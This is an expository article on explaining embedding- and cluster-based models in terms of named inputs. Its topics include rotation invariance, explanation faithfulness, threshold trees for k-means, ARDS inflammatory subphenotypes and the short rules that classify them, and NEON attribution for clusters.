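# Explaining models that decide by learned clusters or embeddings in terms of named inputs

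## How a learned representation hides the inputs

An embedding is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes from its inputs and then uses in their place. For example, a bank's model may turn years of card payments into a few hundred numbers and use only those numbers to predict whether the customer will repay a loan. A cluster is a coarser summary that groups cases because they are close to one another under some measure of distance. Embeddings and cluster assignments are both called learned representations. They are intermediate steps between the inputs and the output, and training determines what they contain.

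Such a model usually takes named inputs that a person can recognise and check, such as income, a blood test result or a word in a text. Its output, such as a refusal or a price, also has a plain meaning. The numbers the model computes in between have no agreed meaning, which makes it hard to say which inputs led to a given decision.

### From purchases to a score

For a loan applicant whose file is a purchase history, the named inputs x are the amount, date and description of each purchase. The model computes an embedding z from x, and some systems then assign z to a cluster c. A last step turns z or c into the output y, here a credit score.

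*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at the digital bank Nubank that scores customers from embeddings, without clusters. The model rewrites each transaction as a short series of tokens, the units that a language model reads. One token records whether money came in or went out, one records which of 21 ranges the amount falls in, three give the month, day and weekday, and the rest spell out the description. The network trains by predicting the next token in customers' histories, so this stage needs no data on who repaid. It computes a list of numbers at every token. Only the last token has the whole history before it, so the list at that position becomes the customer's embedding. A small further network reduces this embedding to a score, and a second round of training on known outcomes adjusts both networks.

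Nothing in this procedure requires any single number in z to stand for anything. Training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors and keeps whatever arrangement of numbers achieves that. The embedding may still contain information about named quantities. *LATTE* (2025), a study of bank-client embeddings, used a linear classifier to tell clients with very low values of a statistic from clients with very high ones. The classifier scored 0.69 for total spending and 0.78 for restaurant spending, so the embedding held part of this information, though no label showed where.

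Other embeddings are learned by comparison instead of prediction. *CARTA* (Chandrahas, Munoz and Bellapu, 2026) compresses a single card transaction into 16 numbers. Training uses no fraud labels, only two damaged copies of each transaction, made by blanking out random fields, and the original fields. The training objective pulls the embeddings of the two copies together, pushes those of other transactions away, and penalises embeddings from which a second network cannot rebuild the original fields.

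Chandrahas and colleagues then ran k-means, the most familiar clustering algorithm, on the 16 numbers. The user of k-means picks the number of clusters K, and the algorithm starts from K provisional centroids. It assigns each case to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its cases, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. Suppose four customers spend 100, 200, 900 and 1,000 a month, and the two starting centroids are 100 and 200. In the first round 100 stands alone, and the other three form a cluster with an average of 700. In the second round 200 is closer to 100 than to 700 and changes sides. The centroids become 150 and 950, and the algorithm stops. Its aim is to make the total squared distance between cases and their centroids small:

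Σₖ Σ_(i in cluster k) ‖zᵢ − mₖ‖², where mₖ is the centroid of cluster k.

The clusters that k-means finds can depend on where it starts. *Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees* (2025) gives a counterexample in which k-means stops at a partition that is not locally optimal. *The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, in the high-dimensional settings it covers, the algorithm will most likely stay at the first partition it produces. The usual precaution is to run k-means from many starting points and keep the tightest result, as van Rijn, Weber and Merz (2026) do with 100 random starts in *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating*. The starting point sometimes matters little, as with the CARTA embedding, where ten runs gave almost identical clusters.

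Those clusters separate risks fairly well. On 590,540 transactions, k-means formed three groups with fraud rates between 2.1% and 8.4%. An analyst could use these groups to decide which transactions to look at first. But a payment belongs to the riskiest group only because its 16 numbers are closest to that group's centroid, which is also 16 numbers. This explanation does not include the merchant, amount or hour.

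Van Rijn and colleagues cluster economic sectors for group life insurance using ratios of observed to expected deaths. They first pull the ratios for small sectors towards the overall average. Each centroid is then an average mortality ratio, which an actuary can read. They order the groups from low to high mortality and derive a price factor for each. Clustering therefore does not by itself hide the inputs. In the card example, the embedding step before clustering hides them.

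### Why the coordinates cannot serve as reasons

The numbers in z can look like reasons for the score, even though they are not named inputs. Suppose z has two coordinates and the score is a weighted sum of them. With z = (2, 1) and weights (1, −1), the score is 2 − 1 = 1. The first coordinate seems to have raised the score by 2 and the second to have lowered it by 1.

Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees changes the embedding to (−1, 2) and the weights to (1, 1). This applicant's score is still 1, and every other applicant's score is also unchanged, but the first coordinate now contributes −1 and the second 2. This rotation only swaps the two contributions, but a rotation of 45 degrees makes one coordinate contribute the whole score and the other nothing.

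| Version of the model | Embedding z | Weights | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 and −1 | 1 |
| Turned by 90° | (−1, 2) | (1, 1) | −1 and 2 | 1 |
| Turned by 45° | (0.71, 2.12) | (1.41, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 |

At other angles, the first coordinate's contribution can be anything between about −1.08 and 2.08. All of these versions make the same predictions, so training gives no basis for preferring one.

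*Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (Papageorgiou, 2026) proves the general case for embeddings of any length. If Q is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), replacing z with Qᵀz and the weights w with Qᵀw leaves the score unchanged: (Qᵀw)ᵀ(Qᵀz) = wᵀQQᵀz = wᵀz, because QQᵀ is the identity. Much the same holds for a scoring network with several layers, because its first layer multiplies the embedding by weights that can absorb the rotation.

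Rescaling, like rotation, can leave every score unchanged, for example when the first coordinate is multiplied by ten and its weight is divided by ten. Unlike rotation, rescaling changes the distances between applicants, so k-means may sort the same people into different clusters even though their scores are the same. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines a broad family of classifiers and language models. It shows that if two models give exactly the same output probabilities, and the embeddings of one fill their space, an invertible linear map connects the two sets of embeddings. If the outputs are only nearly the same, this guarantee fails. The paper constructs pairs of models whose outputs are as close as one likes but whose embeddings are not connected by any linear map, and it reports marked dissimilarity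 of this sort between image classifiers that performed about equally well.

At Netflix, Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025), in *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, compared embeddings of the same users from recommendation models trained on data two weeks apart. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, was 0.013. After a linear realignment that leaves every score unchanged, it was 0.82. Most of the apparent change was therefore a change of coordinate system, and any reason of the form "coordinate 7 was high" would have stopped being valid within two weeks.

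The argument holds only if the next step after the embedding is linear. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out that a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately breaks it. If the model sets negative coordinates to zero before it computes the score, the original (2, 1) stays the same and scores 1, but the turned (−1, 2) becomes (0, 2) and scores 2. Rotation now changes the score, so training may favour some axes over others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this a privileged basis and adds that even then, meaningful features often do not line up with the axes.

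In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each coordinate of one language model with the most similar coordinate of another and measured the correlation on fresh sentences. Across twelve pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop appeared in every pair, so the axes are not wholly arbitrary. But the best rotation they found did far better than the original axes, and a difference of 0.02 is a weak basis for explaining a decision such as a loan refusal.

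A rotation leaves the distances between cases unchanged, and so also the clusters that k-means forms from the same starting cases. Each applicant also keeps their place along a direction defined by the data, such as the line from the average defaulter to the average reliable borrower, because the line rotates with the applicants. The effect of changing an input stays the same too. Suppose that deleting one purchase moves z from (2, 1) to (1, 1), which lowers the score from 1 to 0. After a 90-degree rotation, the same deletion moves z from (−1, 2) to (−1, 1), and the score still falls from 1 to 0. This effect is the most robust of the three because it involves only x and y, so stretching or any other internal change that preserves the outputs also leaves it unchanged.

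### Five kinds of explanation

The most direct approach is attribution, which divides the output, or the difference between two outputs, among the named inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists the main techniques. One can delete or replace an input and record the change in the output, use the gradient (the output's sensitivity to tiny changes in the inputs), or compute Shapley values, which average what an input adds to different combinations of the others. A method that divides a difference needs a reference case, such as an approved applicant, and a different reference case can give a different division. Attribution is also difficult when inputs interact, because the result can't be assigned to any single input. Chandrahas and colleagues observe that a $500 purchase is unremarkable by itself but suspicious at an unusual merchant, at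 an odd hour, from a rarely seen device.

Another approach is to name parts of the representation. *InfoClus* (Lai, Heiter and colleagues, 2025) splits a two-dimensional map of a dataset into clusters and describes each cluster by the few original attributes whose distributions inside it differ most from those in the whole dataset. For directions inside an embedding, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and then look for a name that fits each direction. A good name shows what a part of the representation is associated with, but not whether the output depends on that part.

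One can also imitate the original model with a surrogate, a simpler model that uses named inputs. A short decision tree can imitate a credit model across all applicants, while LIME fits a simple model around a single case. One can check a surrogate by measuring how often it reaches the same decision as the original. But the two can agree while using different inputs. If income and postcode are correlated, a surrogate that uses postcode can match a model that uses income.

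Developers who can design a new model can have it compute the score from named quantities, such as "share of late payments", so that the explanation is part of the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against trusting such designs without testing them. For example, many researchers regarded attention weights, which language models use to combine words, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on that view.

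A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the outcome. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had paid six months of rent on time. Anyone who can run the model on the altered history can check this without interpreting z. In a model that decides by cluster, the change must bring the case closer to another centroid. Many different changes would usually work, including some the applicant can't make, and they don't show how much each input contributed to the original decision.

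### When an explanation is true of the model

All five can produce an explanation that reads well and is wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of the model's behaviour for the case explained. Jacovi and Goldberg, who speak of the model's "true reasoning process", contrast faithfulness with plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would not show how the model works. Experts can be misled too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two published accounts of the same network on the same task that both appeared valid but contradicted each other.

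Jacovi and Goldberg draw a test from the literature that applies directly to the rotation example. It assumes that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. Coordinate contributions fail this test because they are 2 and −1 in one model and −1 and 2 in its rotated copy. The assumption is doubtful in general, since different computations can produce the same outputs, but it is hard to reject for rotated copies, which perform the same calculation in two coordinate systems.

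Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against calling an explanation simply faithful or unfaithful. Every explanation leaves something out, so it will go wrong for some input. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and range of cases. Researchers have competing ways of measuring this.

Explaining one decision differs from explaining the whole model, so the range of cases an explanation covers matters. Income may be the strongest factor across all applicants, while one applicant with ample income is rejected because of missed payments. Likewise, a true description of a cluster may be a poor account of any one member. In the riskiest of the three CARTA clusters, for example, more than nine in ten payments were legitimate.

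Applicants, developers and regulators need different explanations. A refused applicant wants to understand one decision, to correct a wrong entry or do better next time, and attributions and counterfactuals in named inputs suit that purpose. Developers look for faults that recur across many cases. Because they can inspect the model's internals, even rough names for clusters and directions are useful to them. A regulator has to judge whether the stated reasons hold across all customers and whether the model uses inputs that the law forbids, under legal duties that vary by country and industry. The applicant is the least able of the three to notice an unfaithful explanation, because they cannot rerun the model with one payment removed.

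## Describing clusters by simple rules: threshold trees and patient subgroups

When k-means runs directly on named inputs, a person can read its centroids, but it is still hard to say why a case belongs to its cluster because the distance to a centroid combines every input. With 40 inputs, a customer is in cluster 3 because one sum of 40 squared differences is smaller than the sums for the other clusters. A common remedy replaces the clusters with a small decision tree. Each step of the tree compares one named input with one threshold, such as "monthly spending at most 500", and each end point, or leaf, is a cluster. A customer's path through the tree is a short list of conditions that anyone can check.

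*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) gave the first algorithm for building threshold trees with a guarantee on how much looser the clusters become. Its trees have one leaf per cluster, so with K clusters no path has more than K − 1 conditions, however many inputs there are. Some data requires a path with all K − 1 conditions. For example, suppose nine customers each bought a different product and a tenth bought nothing. A tree that gives each customer a separate cluster has to check all nine products to identify the tenth customer, because the buyer of any product it skipped would look the same.

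### Building the tree

The algorithm, Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM), starts from a finished clustering, usually one from k-means, and labels every case with its nearest centroid. For every input, it tries each threshold that leaves at least one centroid on each side and counts the mistakes, meaning the cases that land on the opposite side from their own centroid. The input and threshold with the fewest mistakes become the tree's first split.

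IMM excludes the mistaken cases from later steps and repeats the search on each side with the centroids and cases that remain there. A branch ends when it holds a single centroid. When the finished tree sorts the data, each mistaken case goes to the leaf its values lead to, which is never the leaf for the cluster that k-means gave it.

An example data set has 14 customers with two inputs, x and y. Five lie at (0, 0), five at (4, 4), and one each at (3, 0), (0, 3), (1, 4) and (4, 1). The best two k-means clusters group (3, 0) and (0, 3) with the five at (0, 0), and (1, 4) and (4, 1) with the five at (4, 4). The centroids are (3/7, 3/7) and (25/7, 25/7), and the total squared distance to them is 216/7, or about 30.9. The boundary halfway between the centroids is the line x + y = 4, so k-means in effect checks whether x + y is less than 4. No single threshold on x or y can separate the customers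 into the same two clusters.

| Rule | Customers on the wrong side | Total squared distance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means (x + y below 4) | none | 30.9 | |
| x at most 0.5 | (3, 0) | 34.375 | 11% |
| x at most 2 | (3, 0) and (1, 4) | 37.7 | 22% |
| x at most 3.5 | (1, 4) | 34.375 | 11% |

Thresholds on y give the same figures because the data is symmetric. IMM therefore picks a cut with one mistake, such as x at most 0.5. The tree then puts the customer at (3, 0) in the upper cluster, with the explanation "x is above 0.5". This is true of the customer and the tree, but k-means had put the customer in the lower cluster. If the bank keeps using the k-means clusters and shows customers the tree, this customer gets a false explanation. Switching to the tree's clusters would make the explanation exact but the clustering slightly looser.

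### Why an ordinary decision tree can fail

Dasgupta and colleagues show that training a standard decision tree to predict the cluster labels can produce arbitrarily bad clusters. *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (2025) describes this strategy as common, with accuracy on the labels as the natural measure of success.

Their example has 500 points close to (−2, 0), 500 close to (2, 0), and two distant points at (−2, v) and (2, v), where v is very large. The best three clusters are the two groups of 500 and the distant pair. Each point in the pair is 2 away from their midpoint, so the pair adds only 8 to the total squared distance, whatever v is.

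ID3, a standard tree-building algorithm, chooses the split that leaves the labels least mixed. A left-right split sorts 1,000 of the 1,002 points almost perfectly, so ID3 makes it first, but this also separates the distant pair. A tree with three leaves has only one more split, so at least one distant point ends up in a leaf with a crowd. If v is 100, that point alone raises the total squared distance by nearly 10,000. IMM cuts on height first because that cut makes no mistakes, whereas any left-right cut that separates two centroids makes one by separating a distant point from the centroid between the pair. IMM then separates the crowds without error.

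The ID3 tree can still agree with k-means on 1,001 of the 1,002 labels, an accuracy of 99.9%. Accuracy measures how often the tree correctly explains a k-means label, while cost measures how similar the cases in each of the tree's groups are. Low cost does not guarantee agreement either. Four cases at the corners of a square can be split into left and right pairs or into top and bottom pairs at the same cost, yet the two clusterings differ on two of the four cases. Anyone using a tree as a surrogate for existing clusters should therefore report the agreement rate, even if the algorithm comes with a guarantee on cost.

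### The price of explainability

The price of explainability is the worst-case ratio between the cost of the best tree and the cost of the best unrestricted clustering, over all possible data sets:

price(K) = max over data sets of [cost of the best tree with K leaves ÷ cost of the best K clusters].

The ratio is 1.11 for the 14 customers, but the price of explainability is the worst ratio that any dataset could produce. Researchers study it for k-means and k-medians. K-medians uses medians as centres and adds up the absolute differences in each input instead of squared distances.

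For two clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that some single cut gives an objective at most twice the optimum for k-medians and four times the optimum for k-means. The best cut can do badly only if every cut misplaces many points. The two clusters must then overlap on every input, so their members must already lie far from their centres. This means the optimal clustering also has a high objective, which limits the ratio between the two.

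With more clusters, the two methods diverge. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) settled the k-medians case almost completely in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*. They analysed an algorithm that picks thresholds at random among those that separate at least two centres. They proved that the expected total distance from points to their centres is at most 1 + H(K−1) times that of the original clustering, where H(K−1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K−1). This factor is 2 for two clusters, 3.8 for ten and 6.2 for a hundred. They also constructed data on which every tree gives a total distance about ln K times the optimum, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

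For k-means, the worst-case factor by which a threshold tree increases the clustering error lies between a constant times K and a constant times K ln ln K. The upper bound grows only slightly faster than K, so going from ten clusters to a hundred can make the factor roughly ten times larger, whereas for k-medians it adds about 2.3. The k-means factor grows faster because one cut can put cases with a very distant centre, and k-means squares that distance. *SpEx* (2025) still gives these as the best known bounds.

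Because the algorithm makes random choices, two runs can give the same customer different reasons, and an unlucky run can produce a poor tree despite the guarantee on expected cost. In *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026), an AI research agent called Algorithmist proved that a non-random algorithm can achieve the same k-medians factor if either the number of clusters or the number of inputs is fixed. The agent also produced explainable clusterings that protect the privacy of individual records, with almost equally good guarantees.

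We can infer little about any particular data set from these worst cases, and Gupta and colleagues remark that practical data often has good trees. But they also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a tree within a factor of about (ln K)/2 of the best.

Richer trees can also avoid this loss of clustering quality. *SpEx* cites an extension that reproduces any k-means clustering exactly, though the result is arguably less explainable. In the 14-customer example, one question about x + y would be enough. That question is readable if x and y are two kinds of debt, but much less so if they are age and the number of card payments.

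### Clusters computed in an embedding

These descriptions are useful only if the inputs have names. A tree built on the coordinates of an embedding would produce conditions such as "coordinate 7 is at most 0.3", which explain nothing and would change if the embedding were rotated.

The workaround is to form the clusters in the embedding, then describe them with a second model that uses named inputs. For the clusters of card payments in CARTA, this could be a tree on amount, merchant type and hour. Some insurers set prices using clusters of postcodes, which a tree on crime rates and traffic could describe. Such a tree is a surrogate, and how closely it matches the clusters depends on how much of the information in the embedding the named inputs can express.

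NeurCAM, which Nakul Upadhya and Eldan Cohen introduced in 2024, brings the second model into the clustering itself. It is an additive model, which means that each named input contributes separately to a case's score for each cluster:

s_c(x) = b_c + f_c1(x₁) + f_c2(x₂) + …

Here b_c is a starting value for cluster c, and small neural networks learn the functions f. The scores then become degrees of membership that add up to 1. Suppose that for one payment, the amount adds 1.5 to cluster A's score and the hour subtracts 0.5, while cluster B scores 0. The payment then belongs 73% to A and 27% to B, and the two contributions fully explain this split. NeurCAM can also include terms for pairs of inputs, and it limits how many inputs and pairs it uses.

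Training adjusts these functions to make the clusters tight in the embedding, although the memberships depend only on the named inputs. For text, the embedding can reflect the meaning of whole sentences while the memberships depend on single words or pairs of words. The additive model itself assigns the clusters, so its explanation is exact. But NeurCAM can't separate two texts by something the listed words don't capture, such as irony, even if the embedding does.

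Even this is difficult for images, because "pixel 20,417 is dark" is not a useful reason. An alternative is to represent the cluster by a few of its real members, called exemplars. The simplest choice is the member closest to the centroid. A more thorough method picks a small set such that every member lies within a chosen distance of at least one exemplar. Finding the smallest such set is a version of the set cover problem, which has no known efficient exact solution, so in practice algorithms approximate it.

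Exemplars leave the interpretation to the viewer. Two chest X-rays in one cluster may share a disease or a marker that the scanner printed in the corner, and a doctor looking for disease could easily miss the marker. To find out which they share, one has to trace the cluster assignment back through the model that computed the embedding.

### Two hidden classes of patients

Researchers studying acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) replaced patient subgroups with a short rule and then tried the rule on new patients. ARDS is a common and often fatal lung failure in intensive care. Doctors diagnose it from low blood oxygen and shadows on both lungs in chest images, so the diagnosis covers patients with different underlying biology. No drug has proved effective against it outside Covid-19. Reddy, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Bedside identification of subphenotypes in acute respiratory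 failure (PHIND)*, consider this mix of patients a probable reason, since a drug that helps only some patients can look useless on average.

In 2014 Calfee and colleagues searched for subgroups in two finished trials. According to the 2021 review *The discovery of biological subphenotypes in ARDS*, the trials contributed 473 and 549 patients. The method was latent class analysis, a statistical relative of clustering. It assumes that every patient belongs to one of a few hidden classes and that each variable has its own distribution within each class. After estimating the sizes of the classes and these distributions, it gives each patient a probability of belonging to each class. In the usual form, which treats the variables as independent within a class,

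P(class c given x) = π_c · p_c(x₁) · p_c(x₂) · … ÷ (the same product summed over all classes),

where π_c is the share of patients in class c and p_c(x₁) is the probability of the value x₁ in that class.

For example, suppose 30% of patients belong to the sicker class, and low bicarbonate (a sign of acidic blood) occurs in 60% of them but in 10% of the others. A patient with low bicarbonate then has a 72% probability of belonging to the sicker class, because 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72. Suppose also that a high level of the inflammatory protein interleukin-6 occurs in 80% of the sicker class and 20% of the others. If the patient has that too, the probability rises to 91%.

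Two classes fitted the trial data best. The "hyperinflammatory" class had more inflammatory proteins in the blood and more organ failure than the "hypoinflammatory" class. The 2025 review *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* reports that 90-day mortality in one trial was 44% in the hyperinflammatory class and 23% in the hypoinflammatory class. In the other trial, it was 51% and 19%, respectively.

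The same two classes have been found repeatedly. *Latent Class Analysis-Derived Subphenotypes are Generalizable to Observational Cohorts* repeated the analysis independently on two groups of patients outside drug trials. Two classes fitted best in both, and the sicker class made up 26% of one group and 37% of the other. As a classification of patients, this is considerably more reproducible than most clusterings.

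### From forty variables to three

Latent class models for ARDS use up to 40 variables, and a doctor would have to know the population average of each to standardise its value. Sinha, Delucchi and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Validation of Parsimonious Algorithms to Classify ARDS Phenotypes*, therefore trained simpler surrogate models to predict a patient's class. They first ran latent class analysis on 2,022 patients from three trials, without using outcome data, and again found two classes, with 29% of patients in the hyperinflammatory class.

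Three machine-learning methods ranked the variables, and six were important in all three: the proteins interleukin-6, interleukin-8, protein C and soluble TNF receptor-1, along with bicarbonate and the use of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Sinha and colleagues added these one at a time to a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Accuracy levelled off after three or four variables. Their preferred rule uses interleukin-8, bicarbonate and protein C, and the four-variable version adds vasopressor use.

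On 715 patients from a fourth trial, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.94 with three variables and 0.95 with four. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hyperinflammatory patient receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen hypoinflammatory one. It does not depend on a cut-off, but sorting patients requires one. At a cut-off of 0.5, the three-variable rule identified 74% of the patients whom latent class analysis had classed as hyperinflammatory and correctly excluded 95% of the others. Lowering the cut-off to 0.295 raised the first figure to 84% and reduced the second to 87%, while the share of patients labelled hyperinflammatory rose from 31% to 40%.

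About 35% of these patients were hyperinflammatory according to latent class analysis. At the 0.5 cut-off, the short rule therefore disagreed with the original analysis about roughly one patient in eight. Sinha and colleagues found that latent class analysis was only slightly less certain about the patients the rule misclassified. Those misclassified in either direction still had an average probability of almost 0.9 of belonging to their original class.

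### Treatment effects by subgroup

The subgroups attracted attention because treatments seemed to affect them differently. Pensier and Lorne (2026) summarise much of this evidence in *Inflammatory Subphenotypes for Fluid Management in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*. In one trial, hyperinflammatory patients died less often with generous fluids than with restricted fluids, while the other patients died more often. In another, hyperinflammatory patients did better when the ventilator kept a higher pressure in the lungs at the end of each breath. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, a March 2026 review, notes no benefit and possible harm for the other patients.

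| Treatment | Hyperinflammatory patients | Hypoinflammatory patients |
|---|---|---|
| Generous or restricted fluids | 90-day mortality 40% or 50% | 90-day mortality 26% or 18% |
| Higher ventilator pressure | Better outcomes | No benefit, possible harm |
| Corticosteroids | Apparent benefit | Apparent harm |
| Simvastatin (a cholesterol drug) | Better 28-day survival than placebo | No difference |

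Researchers found these differences by reanalysing data from past treatments. A search through many subgroups and treatments will turn up some differences by chance. The statin results are a reason for caution, because the 2025 review *Advances in acute respiratory distress syndrome* reports the effect for simvastatin but none for rosuvastatin, a closely related drug. *ARDS Subphenotypes as a Guide to Therapy and Enrollment into Therapeutic Trials*, a critique from August 2025, raises the possibility that the original finding was a false positive and notes that no study had confirmed a benefit from choosing patients this way.

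Even a real difference between groups would not be enough to decide how to treat one patient. Pensier and Lorne discuss heart scans of 691 ventilated patients, in which hyperinflammatory patients tended to have a fast, underfilled circulation. This fits the apparent benefit of fluids for them. But the function of the right side of the heart, which often limits how much fluid a patient can tolerate, did not differ between the groups. Some hyperinflammatory patients therefore have a failing right heart and may be harmed by the fluids that seem to help their group, and the label does not distinguish them from the others.

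### The rule at the bedside

Until recently, laboratories took too long to measure the proteins for the label to guide treatment. The PHIND study by Reddy and colleagues enrolled patients at 30 hospitals in the UK and Ireland between 2019 and 2023 and used a benchtop device that gives results in about an hour. Its rule combined interleukin-6, soluble TNF receptor-1 and bicarbonate. Of 490 patients with ARDS, it labelled 89 (18%) hyperinflammatory. Within 60 days, 51% of them died, compared with 28% of the others. The difference remained after adjustment for age, sex, hospital, overall severity of illness and blood oxygen, so the label reflects more than how ill a patient is.

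A second prospective study, SPARC, took place in the United States (Files, Matthay and colleagues, 2026, *Biological subphenotypes in severe acute hypoxaemic respiratory failure*). According to Reddy and colleagues, both studies found that hyperinflammatory patients on high-flow oxygen were more likely to need a breathing tube later. Neither study found a significant difference in mortality between the two labels among patients with similar breathing failure who did not meet the definition of ARDS, though PHIND had only 131 such patients.

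PHIND also shows how much the label depends on choices that have little to do with the patient. Reddy and colleagues call the 0.5 cut-off arbitrary and say that a published alternative of 0.274 would probably have labelled more patients hyperinflammatory. Two laboratory tests from the same manufacturer gave median TNF receptor levels of 5,127 and 3,101 picograms per millilitre for the same group of patients. Because the rule multiplies the measured level by a fixed weight, a patient near the cut-off can change subgroup when the hospital changes its equipment. The bedside device agreed well with the reference test but labelled somewhat fewer patients hyperinflammatory.

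### Explanation or new definition

The short rule computes a probability from three measurements and their weights, and the cut-off turns it into a label. This fully explains the label when the hospital sorts a patient with the rule. It is much less clear that the three measurements explain why latent class analysis would put the patient in the same class.

One problem is that different measurements can assign patients to the classes about equally well. Sinha and colleagues replaced protein C with TNF receptor-1 and obtained similar accuracy. A June 2026 study, *Inflammatory phenotypes in acute respiratory distress syndrome*, assigns the labels from 17 or 18 routine hospital variables. As with any surrogate, a rule's agreement with the original classes does not show which inputs put a patient in a class. High accuracy is also less surprising than it looks, because the proteins in the short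 rules helped define the classes.

The short rule also behaves differently over time. Reddy and colleagues report that the subgroups looked stable over 72 hours under a full latent class model. With a short rule, the share of hyperinflammatory patients fell over the same period, as protein levels in their blood declined. A patient could therefore leave the subgroup under the short rule but remain in it under the full model. PHIND accepted patients up to 72 hours after onset, which may partly explain why it found that 18% were hyperinflammatory when its designers had expected 25%.

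Some patients fit neither label well. *Endotyping in ARDS*, a 2024 study, found three classes instead of two. Nearly everyone in the mild class was hypoinflammatory by the older labels and everyone in the severe class was hyperinflammatory, but the 86 patients in the middle class split about equally between the two. Reddy and colleagues think membership is probably a matter of degree, and they expect more patients to fall near the cut-off as hospitals begin to use short rules. For those patients, "hyperinflammatory" reflects where the threshold was set more than what kind of illness they have. The name can also mislead because it refers to proteins in the blood. *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* cites work in which a classification from lung fluid did not match the one from blood.

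A rule can assign most patients to the right subgroup and still lose the differences in treatment effect that made the subgroups interesting. A three-variable model built from a single trial before 2020 identified the subgroups with good accuracy, but Sinha and colleagues report that the differences in treatment effect disappeared when patients were sorted with it. When patients in the simvastatin trial were sorted with one of the newer rules, which had an AUC of 0.92, hyperinflammatory patients who took the drug again had better survival at 28 days, although the difference was no longer statistically significant at 90 days. Sinha and colleagues could not test the fluid and ventilator effects fairly, because they had used those trials to build the rules.

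The short rule is therefore better understood as defining a new subgroup that overlaps heavily with the old one. PHIND now directly supports the rule's link to mortality, but its link to treatment needs separate trials. One of these, PANTHER, began recruiting in November 2025 and is testing simvastatin and other drugs in patients whom doctors sort at the bedside. If simvastatin works there, the result will apply to the subgroup the bedside rule defines, including patients whom the original analysis would have placed in the other class.

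## Tracing a cluster or a similarity back to the inputs: the chest X-ray case

A threshold tree or a short clinical rule approximates a clustering and can disagree with it. Another approach keeps the original clustering and traces its result back through the arithmetic to the inputs. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, 2019) does this by rewriting a finished k-means clustering as a small neural network with the same output, then dividing that output among the inputs with a technique developed for neural networks. The method, called NEON (short for "neuralization-propagation"), needs no retraining.

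### K-means as a two-layer network

K-means puts a case x in cluster c if the centroid μ_c is closer than every other centroid. The evidence for c against one rival k is therefore how much further away the rival's centroid is, in squared distance:

h_k = ‖x − μ_k‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖².

When we expand the two squares, ‖x‖² appears once with each sign and cancels. What remains is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

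h_k = w·x + b, where w = 2(μ_c − μ_k) and b = ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖².

A single unit of a neural network computes this kind of sum. The network's first layer has one unit for each rival, and its second layer takes the smallest of their values, because a case belongs to c only if c beats every rival. The case is in c if this minimum is positive. Because a negative minimum doesn't show which other cluster the case is in, each cluster needs its own network. *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022) makes this point, and uses the method to trace clusters of stock-market states back to industrial sectors.

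Suppose cluster A's centroid is (1, 4), cluster B's is (3, 1), and a case has the values (1.5, 3). Its squared distance is 1.25 to A and 6.25 to B, so the evidence for A is 6.25 − 1.25 = 5. The network gets the same result from w = (−4, 6) and b = 10 − 17 = −7, since −6 + 18 − 7 = 5.

Dividing the 5 between the two inputs requires a reference point. The sum above uses (0, 0), which leaves −7 that belongs to neither input. The midpoint between the centroids, (2, 2.5), is a more natural choice because the evidence there is zero. Compared with the midpoint, the case is 0.5 lower on input 1 and 0.5 higher on input 2, so input 1 contributes (−4)(−0.5) = 2 and input 2 contributes 6 × 0.5 = 3.

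| Reference point | Input 1 | Input 2 | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin (0, 0) | −6 | 18 | −7 | 5 |
| Midpoint (2, 2.5) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Nearest point on the boundary (1.88, 2.42) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 5 |

Each midpoint share is the squared distance to B minus the squared distance to A, measured on that input alone. On input 1, this is 2.25 minus 0.25, or 2. On input 2, it is 4 minus 1, or 3. But all three rows are correct divisions of the same 5, and Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that there is a wide choice of reference points. They warn that the origin can be far from the data and can produce negative shares.

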